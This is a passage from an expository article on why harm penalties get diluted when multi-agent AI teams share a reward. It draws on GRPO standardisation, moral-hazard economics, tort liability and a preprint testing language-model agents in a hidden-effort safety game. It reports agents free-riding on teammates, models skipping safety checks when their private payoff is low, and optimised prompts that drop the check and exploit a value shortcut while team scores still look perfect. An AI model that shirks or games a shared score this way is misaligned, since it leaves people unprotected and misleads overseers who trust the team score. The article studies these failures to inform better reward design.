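Here ε is the most that one agent's choice can move the expected return away from its average, B is the largest possible size of ∇ln π for the agent being trained, and γ, which is below 1, is the weight given to later rewards. The proof uses the fact that the variance of the team's return in a given situation is no larger than the sum of the variances that the individual agents' choices produce, so linear growth is an upper limit. In a more detailed version of the bound, each teammate contributes its own ε², so one teammate whose actions move the score by 10 points can add as much variance as 100 teammates whose actions move it by 1.

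An agent can remove much of this variance by using a better baseline. COMA, an earlier training method, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the team's return from the situation and all the agents' actions. COMA then subtracts the average prediction over one agent's possible actions, with the teammates' actions held fixed. Kuba and colleagues proved that this method removes n from the bound if the critic's predictions are exact. In practice, the critic has to learn from the same noisy team returns.

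The agent's own rare choices can still be a problem. In one of their numerical examples, an agent chooses among actions worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The variance of its update is 1,015 under COMA and 673 under the best possible baseline. A rare major violation with a heavy penalty is like the action worth 100, but with a large negative value, so its penalty produces erratic updates even when teammates add no noise.

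Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the growth in variance directly. In their congestion game, each of N agents sends one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all agents share a cost that is highest when resources with little capacity are overloaded. They could compute the game's exact policy gradient and measure how far sampled gradients strayed from it. They drew 4,000 joint actions for each team size and repeated this with five random sets of capacities and policies. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. Yang and Liu call this almost linear, although the team grew 300-fold and the variance about 640-fold. The number of resources grew with the team, so the game does not isolate the effect of adding teammates.

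Yang and Liu's remedy uses a mathematical model of the system's efficient state, such as a balanced load across servers. Each agent receives a signal showing whether its action moved the part of the system it affects towards that state. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. The training update weights the signal by α and the ordinary policy gradient by 1 − α.

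They tested the method on a simulated cloud-computing service and compared it with two standard methods that trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. All three performed about equally well with two agents. With ten, the guided method scored −9.7, while the others scored −29.4 and −28.7 (closer to zero is better). The guided method also worked with 1,500 agents, while the others failed to learn at that scale.

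The remedy is less promising for harm, because few harms have such a reference model. For teams of 100 or more, Yang and Liu set α to 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the team score. A harm penalty that appeared only in the team score would have that same low weight and would still be subject to the teammates' noise. Yang and Liu prove that the guidance leaves the original objective's solutions unchanged, but they assume that moving towards the reference state always improves the expected team return. This assumption can fail if a harmful act is one way to balance the load.

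### What standardising scores does to a penalty

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt k receives the advantage

A_k = (R_k − μ)/σ,

where R_k is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. As Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In a team attempt, that includes the tokens of teammates who did nothing wrong. Only 4 of the 56 core methods in the survey deal with several agents.

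A single group of attempts provides little evidence about one agent's act. Suppose a team makes eight attempts, one of which contains a violation with a 1-point penalty, and each agent adds normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the team's score. In a team of five, the attempt with the violation scores below the average of the other seven about 66% of the time. In a team of 100, this happens only about 54% of the time, and in the other 46% of groups the update makes the violation more likely.

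If a designer adds all of an agent's rewards together before standardising them, dividing by σ preserves their relative sizes within a group, so a private gain of 4 and a penalty of 20 keep their ratio of one to five. But σ differs between groups, and the penalty itself affects it. Suppose seven attempts receive the same score and the eighth scores f points lower because of a violation. The standard deviation is then f√7/8, and the violating attempt's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of f. A loss of 3 points and a loss of 16 therefore produce the same update unless both violations occur in the same group.

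*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about groups of two, where standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example in which two attempts that score 0 and 2 receive the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1. In both cases the worse attempt still receives the lower advantage, but that advantage is the same however much worse the attempt was.

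Dividing by σ removes information about the penalty's size, which can make training favor a violation with a negative expected score when detection is uncertain. The economists' rule of dividing the fine by the chance of detection relies on rare, heavy fines to outweigh frequent, small gains. Suppose a violation brings a gain of 1 point and a 10% chance of a 20-point penalty, so its expected score is −1. If one attempt in a group of eight commits the violation and the other seven receive equal scores, its advantage is +2.65 when nobody detects it and −2.65 when someone does. The average is about +2.1, so training makes the violation more likely, and increasing the penalty can't prevent this. If the procedure subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ, the average is correctly negative, at about −0.9. Noise from teammates reduces the distortion by making σ more similar across groups, but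 it also makes the penalty harder for the learner to detect.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides evidence that changing a reward's weight can have no effect. It reports that language-model agents trained using GRPO with an added reward for prediction collapsed at every coefficient tested, with no trend across a tenfold range. When the prediction reward accounted for most of the spread within a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, cancelled the coefficient. A designer who raised a harm penalty in the same circumstances might also see no change.

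Dividing by σ also magnifies noise when the attempts earn nearly the same reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and shows that standardising turns even very small differences into roughly full-sized updates. Removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference when they were exact scores of 0 or 1.

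Some methods standardise each reward separately and then add the results, which can keep one reward from dominating the gradient. In one test in *Two is better than one* (2026), when two rewards were added before being standardised, one dominated by roughly a factor of ten. *GDPO* proposes separate standardisation as a general method, partly because it preserves more of the distinctions between combinations of rewards. But if the private gain is one reward and the team score, including the penalty, is another, separate standardisation shrinks the penalty as the team grows.

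Take the earlier violations, with private gains of 2 and 4 and penalties of 5 and 20, under full broadcast. Suppose the private reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the team score one of 2√n, because each agent adds noise. Relative to complying, a violation with gain g and penalty f then changes the agent's standardised score by

g/2 − f/(2√n).

| Agents | Minor violation | Major violation | Best act |
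|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −8 | Comply |
| 9 | 0.17 | −1.33 | Minor violation |
| 36 | 0.58 | 0.33 | Minor violation |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.75 | Major violation |

Each agent still receives the full 5- or 20-point penalty in the raw team score, but standardising divides it by a number that grows with √n. This weakens the penalty more slowly than an equal split does. The major violation becomes the best act with more than 56 agents, compared with more than seven under an equal split. The weakening is also harder to notice, because the written reward contains no division by team size. Giving the penalty its own category would protect it from noise in the team's task score, but only violations would then cause variation in that category, so a lone violation would again receive the same advantage whatever its penalty.

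### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Training on a shared reward can also teach an agent to contribute almost nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2025) reports this behaviour in ReMA, an existing method for training a pair of agents on mathematics. One agent plans and monitors the work, the other carries out the steps, and they take turns. Both use the same network with different instructions. ReMA rewards only the final answer and assigns the resulting advantage to every turn.

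Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the network's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the influence of the agent meant to do the calculations fell almost to zero. It often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised the planner's text. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but that agent's influence was still lower than before training.

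Zhang and colleagues propose that the cause is ReMA's training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, T, to avoid favouring long exchanges. If two attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter attempt receives twice the weight. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent took fewer turns, so successful ones received more reinforcement per turn. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalises short failures less, but dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty on each turn larger, so their explanation works only for successful attempts.

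Their remedy removes the division by T and adds two forms of credit. One rewards a step according to its estimated influence on the next step, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. The other rewards the second agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when this makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

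| Training method | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
| One agent, GRPO | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.43% | 62.49% |

Before the remedy, the pair did worse than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the remedy one at a time and tested the smaller model on four benchmarks. Restoring the division by T lowered accuracy on the largest benchmark, a set of olympiad problems, from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the credit for influence instead lowered it to 45.3%. The influence credit also mattered more on two of the other three benchmarks and equally on the last. The division by T therefore explains at most part of the pair's poor performance, and giving each step its own credit seems to have mattered at least as much.

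The study concerns agents' effort. No agent could gain by damaging anything, and the experiment included no penalties for harmful acts. It shows that a team can keep most of its accuracy while one member nearly stops contributing, so a steady team score is poor evidence that each agent is behaving as intended. The remedy would need changes before a designer could use it against harm, because credit for influence depends on how much a step changes what follows, and a harmful step can change a great deal. Under the harm ordering, that credit would count as a private gain, and it could be larger for the more harmful of two acts.

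## Moral hazard in teams, and a test on language-model agents

The agent that left its turns blank in the ReMA experiments behaved much like a free-riding employee. Economists treat free-riding as a form of moral hazard, which arises when effort or care is burdensome to the person providing it and hidden from whoever pays for it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) showed that if a team divides its whole output among its members, no way of dividing it leads all of them to work as hard as they should. His theorem also applies to care, because a member who skips a safety check saves work but harms the shared result.

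### Why a balanced budget fails

A team has n ≥ 2 members. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). The team's output x(a) rises with everyone's effort. Nobody can observe individual effort, so member i's payment sᵢ(x) can depend only on output. The payment rule satisfies budget balance if the payments add up to x at every level of output. A payment can be negative, which makes it a fine.

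Efficient effort maximises output minus everyone's costs. At that point, a little more effort from any member adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

But each member maximises their own payment minus their own cost, and so chooses an effort at which

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that member i gains or loses a full point whenever output changes by a point. This has to be true of all n members at once, but a balanced budget requires their n rates to add up to 1, so the average rate is only 1/n.

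Border (2004) points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes on Holmström's article, that this short proof covers only smooth payment rules, because a rule under which pay drops suddenly at some level of output has no slope there. The general proof compares the efficient output x* with a slightly smaller output, x* − ε. Any member could cause that shortfall alone by working less, and the saved effort would be worth almost exactly ε to that member, because marginal cost equals marginal output at the efficient point. Since nobody can tell who caused the shortfall, the rule has to cut every member's pay by about ε to deter this, or nε in total for n members, but under a balanced budget total pay falls by only ε.

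The loss can be large. Suppose that a team of ten splits its output equally, each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and an effort of a costs the member a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each. Output is then 10, and each member receives 1, bears a cost of 0.5, and is left with 0.5. But a member keeps only a tenth of what extra effort produces and so chooses an effort of 0.1. Output falls to 1, and each member is left with 0.095 after costs.

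Human teams show the same pattern. Gaynor and Gertler (1990), in *Moral Hazard in Partnerships*, found that physicians in partnerships were significantly less productive when they shared more of their output, and significantly more productive in smaller groups.

### Holmström's remedy and its weaknesses

Holmström's solution was to stop balancing the budget. Each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches x* and nothing if it falls short, and an outsider keeps the rest. In the team of ten, a payment of 1 each is enough, because a member who slackens saves at most 0.5 in effort and loses 1. The nine colleagues who did nothing wrong also lose 1 each. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners outside the workforce. Ambient taxes on pollution and joint liability in law also penalise a group for a result that one member may have caused.

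The remedy deters a first offence but provides no marginal deterrence. A member who puts in an effort of 0.9 misses the target and ends up with −0.405, while one who does nothing ends up with 0. A member who is going to miss the target therefore does best by making no effort. This fails the harm ordering, for the reason Beccaria gave. A different unbalanced rule avoids the problem by paying each member the entire output minus a fixed fee of 9. Each member still receives 1 at full effort, and each lost unit of output reduces every member's payment by 1, so a larger shortfall brings a larger penalty. This rule is full broadcast with a constant subtracted. In the example, it makes an effort of 1 each member's best choice whatever the others do.

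The fixed target also permits other equilibria, in which no member gains by changing only their own effort. In one, nobody works, because a single member would have to supply an effort of 10, at a cost of 50, to earn a payment of 1. In another, one member contributes 0.6 and the other nine contribute about 1.04 each, because they would rather do the extra work than lose the payment.

The whole team can also lose its pay through bad luck, when output falls short even though everyone worked. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, treated the employer's problem somewhat like a statistical test on joint output and concluded that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which noise from teammates makes one agent's violation harder to detect.

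The outsider also has an incentive to make the team fail. If the team of ten barely misses its target, the outsider collects almost 10, compared with nothing when the team succeeds. Paying one member 2 to work slightly less would leave the outsider with almost 8. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that the outsider's moral hazard helps explain why firms rely on active supervision more often than on schemes of this kind, even though supervision uses resources. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when such cheating is possible and designed a payment scheme for the outsider that removes the incentive to cheat.

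An honest outsider may still be unwilling to punish the innocent. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models an employer who wants to blame only a member who was responsible for a failure. At most one member can be responsible, and the employer cannot tell which, so the employer blames nobody. The members foresee this and contribute nothing. Naming one responsible member in advance solves the problem, provided that the employer cannot blame anyone else. That member then has a reason to ask the others for help, and they give it because they are committed to one another.

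### Lotteries and contests that balance the budget

Holmström's theorem assumes that members value money in proportion to its amount. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that if members dislike risk, a team can balance its budget and still get efficient effort by punishing at random. Under a "scapegoat" contract, a shortfall costs one randomly chosen member a large sum, which the others share. Under a "massacre" contract, all members but one, chosen at random, pay a fine, and the remaining member receives all the money. Suppose the team of ten barely misses its target and each member can pay a fine of at most 2. The scapegoat contract takes 2 from one member and gives the other nine about 1.33 each. The massacre contract takes 2 from each of nine members and gives the tenth about 28.

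The average payment is about 1 in both cases, the same as when everyone works, so only the risk deters shirking. The massacre contract is the riskiest one that the limit on fines allows, and Rasmusen proved that it achieves efficient effort whenever any budget-balancing contract can. But output in his model does not vary by chance. He warned that the massacre contract might lose its advantage if bad luck could trigger it, since it would then punish more people by accident.

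Random punishment is of little use for an agent trained to maximise its expected score. Every lottery that balances the budget and treats the members alike gives each of them 1/n of the output on average, so it dilutes the penalty exactly as an equal split does and adds noise. But if training standardises scores, two lotteries with the same average payments can have opposite effects. Suppose the training procedure compares eight attempts, seven with equal scores and one with a shortfall. The attempt with the shortfall gets an advantage of −2.65 if the agent's score drops and +2.65 if it rises. After a shortfall, the massacre contract lowers the agent's score nine times in ten, while the scapegoat contract raises it nine times in ten. Training would therefore discourage the shortfall under the massacre contract and encourage it under the scapegoat contract.

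A contest between teams can restore incentives without relying on risk. In *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production*, the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. If two teams of n members each split their income equally, and the transfer is t points for each point of difference, a member who produces one more point brings the team 1 + t and receives (1 + t)/n, which equals 1 when t is n − 1. The theorem does not rule this out because there are now two observable outputs. The transfer only moves income between the teams, so their combined budget balances although neither team's does alone.

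Under the scheme, each member does best by making the efficient contribution, whatever the others do. In an experiment where people chose how much to contribute to a group project, it raised contributions almost to the optimum when the transfer was large enough. Further comparisons indicated that most of the effect came from the higher return on contributing and the introduction of competition, not from information about other groups or the risk of losing money.

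The effect of competition fits poorly with Holmström's theory. In the working-paper version of his article, Holmström (1981) concluded that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides, and that "Competition per se is worthless." The effect may arise because people enjoy winning. A trained agent would respond to the higher return, but the contest would also reward it for harming the other team. With ten members per team and a transfer of 9, reducing the rival's output by 1 point earns each member 0.9.

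### Training scores are not money

The points that a training procedure subtracts don't go to anyone, so a designer doesn't need lotteries or contests. Nobody gains from the team's failure, and the agents can't later agree to share the lost points. The procedure also applies the penalty automatically, so enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish the innocent.

Economists have also relaxed the balanced budget. In the model in *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024), an employer may lose money on some outcomes to motivate the team. But payments still cost the employer money, so strong incentives have to go where they are most effective, which depends partly on how each person's effort affects everyone else's. A designer who can give out points for free doesn't have that reason to ration them.

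Full broadcast also aligns the agents' interests. This kind of alignment is central to *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017), which considers an employer who knows only some of the actions a team can take and wants a contract that performs acceptably whatever the unknown actions are. Designers are often in that position because they cannot list every harmful act in advance.

Holmström's theorem therefore does not prevent designers from imposing full penalties in training. If an agent bears only 1/n of a penalty, it is because the designer chose to divide it. The theorem would apply again if the designer rewarded agents with something scarce, such as shares of a fixed pool of computing time. Flat penalties, noise and bad equilibria remain problems even when points are not scarce, as the example of the team that loses 20 points for any violation showed.

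### A hidden-effort game for language models

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Dane Malenfant of McGill University and the research institute Mila, turns Holmström's problem into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each agent has a case with several options, for example A worth 13 points, C worth 8, B worth 6 and D worth 2. One option is unsafe, but the agent can't see which. The agents form a ring, and each can check only the next agent's case.

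Each agent in the game first chooses between answering an easy question about its own case, which earns a local reward of 0.35, and making a query to learn which option is unsafe in the next agent's case, which deducts a query cost k. An agent that queries can then post a warning on a shared board. Finally, every agent picks an option and earns 0.15 if it picks the most valuable safe one. If all of them do, the team earns a further reward. An agent that queries therefore gives up 0.35 + k, while its warning helps a teammate.

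To isolate this conflict, Malenfant paired each model with a scripted partner. The partner's behaviour guarantees that the model picks the right option in its own case, so it earns 0.15 either way. The team succeeds only if the model queries. Team success is worth 1 point to the two agents together, and the model's private share of that point is α. Its two possible scores are

query: 0.15 + α − k
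answer the local question: 0.15 + 0.35.

Querying scores higher if

α > 0.35 + k.

When the query cost k is 0.10, an agent gains from making the query only if its private share exceeds 0.45. The pair as a whole gains whenever 0.35 + k is less than 1, so at any share below 0.45 the query benefits the team but not the agent that makes it.

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of private share and query cost on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Each model made 3,015 decisions. The measured boundary is the share at which a model queries half the time. The error is the average distance between the measured boundary and the predicted share over nine query costs.

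| Model | Average error | Queries with share 0.05 below boundary | Queries at boundary | Queries with share 0.05 above | Queries in all decisions where querying scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
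| Fable 5 | No boundary | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private interest almost perfectly. Their errors differ because Sol usually queried when both acts scored exactly the same, and Nemotron usually didn't. The nearest shares tested were 0.05 to either side of such a tie, so this difference moves Sol's estimated boundary slightly below the prediction and Nemotron's slightly above it.

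The small error for Opus is misleading because it describes only Opus's switch near the boundary. Just below the boundary, where it lost 0.05 points by querying, Opus queried 14.8% of the time, but it queried more often when the private loss was larger. When its private share was zero, it queried about two-thirds of the time. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every combination, so they have no measurable boundary.

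These departures weren't arithmetic mistakes, since four of the models always answered correctly when asked separately which act earned more, and Nemotron did so 99.7% of the time. Fable typically acknowledged the private loss but rejected it as a reason to choose differently, once writing, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Such explanations are consistent with a preference for safety, though Malenfant does not claim that they reveal what caused the choice.

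The results are good evidence that a reduced private share can stop some capable models from protecting a teammate. Sol went from never querying to always querying as its share crossed the boundary, with nothing else at stake. But every model had the payoffs in its prompt, and no model's parameters changed, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from the same payoffs during training. The models that accepted a private loss might stop if training made them better at maximising their score, but Malenfant did not test this.

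Malenfant fine-tuned several smaller models on scripted examples of good play or on rewards for matching a target action, but none of them learned from a divided team reward. The game also offers only a choice between helping and not helping, so it can't show whether an agent that is going to do harm would choose the lesser harm. Malenfant is the only author, and no one has yet independently repeated the work, though he has published the code, prompts and data.

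### When every player is a model

In the full game, every agent is a copy of the model under test, and the copies have to query, warn each other and use the warnings. With two agents and a query cost of 0.10, each scores 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it scores −0.10 and its partner scores 0.50. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which both query and another in which neither does. An agent should query only if it believes its partner is at least 90% likely to query. Holmström's scheme has the same difficulty, because everyone can end up not working when they expect the others not to work.

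Both agents are better off querying as long as the query cost k is below 0.30. Above 0.15, however, mutual querying is unstable, because an agent whose partner queries does better by answering the local question. Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Between 0.15 and 0.30, it usually chose what was best for the pair, although it could have gained by answering the local question instead. A model that expects its copy to reason as it does would choose this way, but the experiment doesn't show that Sol reasoned this way.

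Fable queried far less often in the full game than in the scripted experiment. In the scripted experiment, it queried in 97.9% of the decisions in which querying lowered its own score. In the full game, it queried 26.7% of the time when a query reduced the score by 0.10, and 5.6% when the reduction was 0.15. The scripted prompt stated that the partner would certainly make an unsafe choice without the query, while in the full game Fable had to infer the danger. Whether Fable protected a teammate seems to have depended heavily on how clearly the prompt described the harm.

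Team success alone would be a poor measure of willingness to help. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried 77.8% of the time, but only 9.2% of its agents received a correct warning and then chose correctly, and its teams never succeeded. Other models failed because they didn't write their actions in the required format.

Malenfant also varied the number of agents from 2 to 10, keeping the query cost at 0.10. Each cell shows the query rate, then the team success rate.

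| Agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100%, 100% | 90.0%, 77.8% | 47.8%, 17.8% | 36.7%, 15.6% |
| 3 | 100%, 100% | 74.1%, 31.1% | 33.3%, 2.2% | 45.9%, 13.3% |
| 5 | 97.3%, 86.7% | 38.2%, 2.2% | 27.1%, 0% | 41.3%, 0% |
| 10 | 96.0%, 68.9% | 14.7%, 0% | 17.6%, 0% | 43.8%, 0% |

Each agent stood to gain 0.50 from team success at every team size, because the total value of success grew with the team. The decline in Opus's queries was therefore not the effect of a diluted share. However, in a larger team, more teammates also had to query. A query is worthwhile only if each teammate queries with a probability of at least 90% in a team of two and about 98.8% in a team of ten. Opus's shift to the local reward makes sense if it did not expect everyone else to cooperate.

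Sol kept querying even when doing so lowered its own expected payoff. If each of nine teammates queries 96% of the time, all nine query only about 69% of the time, so the expected gain from a query is about 0.35, less than the 0.45 it costs. Sol's team success declined simply because all ten agents have to choose correctly and each does so 96% of the time. Muse's decline is harder to interpret because an invalid first action counts as a decision not to query, and in teams of ten only 12.7% of its agents wrote every action in a valid format.

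A test of dilution would keep the team's total reward at 1 point and split it equally. If an agent loses 0.10 points for each query it makes, the predicted boundary is a share of 0.45, which lies between the shares in a team of two (0.50) and a team of three (0.33). An agent following its private interest would query in the team of two, if it could rely on its partner, and stop when a third member joined.

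### Better team scores with fewer checks

Malenfant then used an optimiser called GEPA to improve the models' instructions. GEPA has a model review its past attempts and their scores and propose new wording for its prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Afterwards, Muse's agents avoided hazards while rarely checking for them. Their team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while their query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

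They could do so because the unsafe option was always the one with the highest value, which the instructions never mentioned. In three separate runs, the optimiser arrived at the same rule for Muse, which was to avoid the highest-value option and take the next one. Two agents that follow this rule also collect their local rewards and score 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 each for two that query and warn each other.

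To find out what the new prompts depended on, Malenfant kept them fixed and changed which options were unsafe. When an option's value no longer predicted whether it was unsafe, Muse's team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-value option was always the unsafe one, team success fell to 0%. A scripted policy that follows the same rule picked an unsafe option about 27% of the time in the first case. It never picked one in the second, and failed only because it kept passing over the best option, which was now safe.

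Opus reached 100% success with all three of its optimised prompts. One prompt made it query every time, and its success stayed at 100% under both changes. The other two used the rule about values, and their success fell to 12.5% and then 0%. The team score on the original game did not show which prompts had dropped the safety check.

The unoptimised models are a less reliable comparison. Opus queried 90.0% of the time in the original game and almost never in the changed versions, even though agents decide whether to query before they can learn which version they are in. The figures come from separate sets of runs, so something other than the position of the hazard probably differed. This doesn't affect the comparison of each fixed prompt with itself.

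### Rewarding the check for its effect

CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative optimiser, rewards a query for the difference it makes. For each visible case, it creates versions that look identical but have different hidden hazards. With two agents, there are four versions, because the unsafe option can be either of the two most valuable options in each case. No rule based on visible values can solve all four. CREDIT then replays the game with and without the agent's query and calculates

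value of the query = score with the query − best score with a local answer instead.

The calculation includes the query cost and the lost local reward. It is related to a difference reward, except that an agent receives credit only if it queries in all four versions and the query improves the score in every one. The credit is the smallest of the four improvements. CREDIT also trains the stages separately before combining them, so that a badly written warning doesn't prevent a useful query from being rewarded.

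With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time, in the original game and under both changes. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B's team success in the original game was 42.2%, compared with 2.9% after ordinary GEPA, and its agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

The credit for a query's effect explains less of this success than the method's name suggests. Suppose both Opus agents query, for a score of 0.55, and CREDIT replaces one query with a local answer. If the uninformed teammate then chooses wrongly, the score is 0.20, so the query raised the score by 0.35. If the teammate guesses correctly, the score is 0.775, so the query lowered it by 0.225. The query earns no credit because it must improve the score in every version. Queries earned no such credit in any of Opus's three training runs. Opus had learned to query in an earlier stage, which compares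 the worst outcomes of the two acts, and its prompts could reach the stopping score without this credit.

Choosing by the worst outcome protects a teammate when the hazard is unpredictable, but it also leads agents to keep making checks that achieve nothing. When the lowest-value option was always unsafe, Opus still queried every time, though no query improved the score. Two agents that query in that version score 0.55 each, but they would score 1.00 if they answered their local questions and picked the most valuable option without checking.

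## Group liability in law and economics

Holmström's theorem depends on a balanced budget, and tort law, which determines who compensates the victim of an injury, has a similar restriction. Golding (1982) points out in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* that victims usually can't recover more than the damage. When several parties cause one injury, their payments therefore total no more than the harm, and the rule for dividing them affects how careful each party is.

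### How courts divide damages

Under several liability, each defendant pays only the share of the damages the court attributes to it. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of the liable defendants. If two firms are equally responsible for $100 in damages and one is bankrupt, the victim recovers $50 under several liability and $100 under joint and several liability.

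A defendant that has paid more than its share may have a right of contribution, which lets it recover some of the money from the other liable parties. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, explain that courts usually set these contributions equally or according to fault. Without this right, a defendant's expected share depends on how likely the victim is to sue it rather than someone else.

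Guttel, Procaccia and Winter report in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* that nearly 40 US states have changed their liability rules for cases with multiple injurers. Most of these reforms replaced joint and several liability with several liability, partly because legislators thought that holding firms liable for harm done by others made those firms too cautious.

Courts also need a rule for deciding who is liable. Strict liability makes everyone who caused the harm pay, however careful they were. A negligence rule makes a party pay only if its care fell below a standard, called due care, so if everyone took due care, the victim bears the loss.

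### Strict liability and diluted care

Guttel and colleagues give the example of two factories beside a lake. Pollution does damage of 10, but only if both factories discharge waste, and either could prevent the damage with a filter that costs 6. One filter is worth buying because it costs less than the damage it prevents. But if the factories share strict liability equally, each expects to pay 5 for the damage, so neither buys a filter. Joint and several liability makes no difference here, because both factories can afford to pay and each ends up paying half after contribution.

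Dividing damages by measured contribution still weakens care, though less than an equal split does. Kornhauser and Revesz analyse two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each additional load does more damage than the last. To put numbers on their model, if the damage equals the square of the total number of loads and each firm dumps one load, the damage is 4 and each firm pays 2. If one firm then dumps a second load, the damage rises to 9, and that firm pays two-thirds of it, or 6. Its payment rises by 4 while the damage rises by 5, because the other firm now pays 3 instead of 2. The firm therefore profits from a second load that is worth 4.5 to it, even though that load adds 5 in damage.

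If ten firms each dump one load and one of them then dumps a second, the damage rises by 21. That firm's payment rises by 12 under proportional division, but by only 2.1 under an equal split. As the number of firms grows, the share of the added damage that the firm pays falls towards one half under proportional division and towards zero under an equal split. Proportional division requires a measure of how much each party contributed, which a training procedure with only a team score doesn't have.

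Charging each party more than its share would remove the dilution. In the factory example, each factory would buy a filter if it expected to pay the full 10 whenever the lake was polluted and the other factory had no filter. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* makes this point about two chemicals that explode when they mix. Strict liability could give both parties the right incentive if each faced 100% of the damages, but together they would then pay twice the damage.

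### How a negligence rule restores the incentive

Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that a negligence rule can restore incentives without collecting more than the damage. If the court sets the standard of care correctly, every party takes due care, no matter how the court would divide damages among careless parties.

Golding gives a short proof. Two parties choose levels of care x and y, and each unit of care costs w. An accident happens with probability P(x, y) and does damage A. Efficient care, x* and y*, minimises the total cost

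wx + wy + P(x, y)A,

and the court uses x* and y* as its standards. If the second party takes due care, the first can either take due care at a cost of wx*, or take less and face the whole loss, for an expected cost of

wx + P(x, y*)A.

This second expression is the total cost minus a constant, so it is smallest at x*. Even at x*, it would exceed wx* because it includes the cost of accidents. The first party therefore does best by taking due care.

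It remains to rule out an equilibrium in which both parties are careless. Let their levels of care be x′ and y′, and let s be the first party's share of the damages. For neither to prefer due care, it must be true that

wx′ + sP(x′, y′)A < wx*
wy′ + (1 − s)P(x′, y′)A < wy*.

Adding the two lines removes s and gives a total cost below wx* + wy*. This is impossible because the lowest possible total cost is wx* + wy* plus the expected cost of accidents.

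Holmström's theorem does not apply because the court observes how careful each party was, while Holmström's employer observes only the team's output. The result also depends on joint and several liability. If a careful party owes nothing and a careless one owes only its own share, the victim bears the rest of the loss. Suppose the standard in the landfill example is one load per firm, and a firm that exceeds it pays only for the damage that due care would have prevented.

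| Rule | Extra payment for a second load | Firm's choice if the load is worth 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, joint or several | 4 | Dump it |
| Negligence, joint and several liability | 5 | Comply |
| Negligence, several liability | 3.33 | Dump it |

Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, concluded that several of the rules common-law courts use to apportion damages are inefficient.

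The negligence rule also provides marginal deterrence when everyone else is careful. A lone careless party pays for the whole expected loss, which grows as its care declines, so it pays more for a more careless act. When others are careless too, they share the payment, and the extra amount the party pays for the more careless act shrinks.

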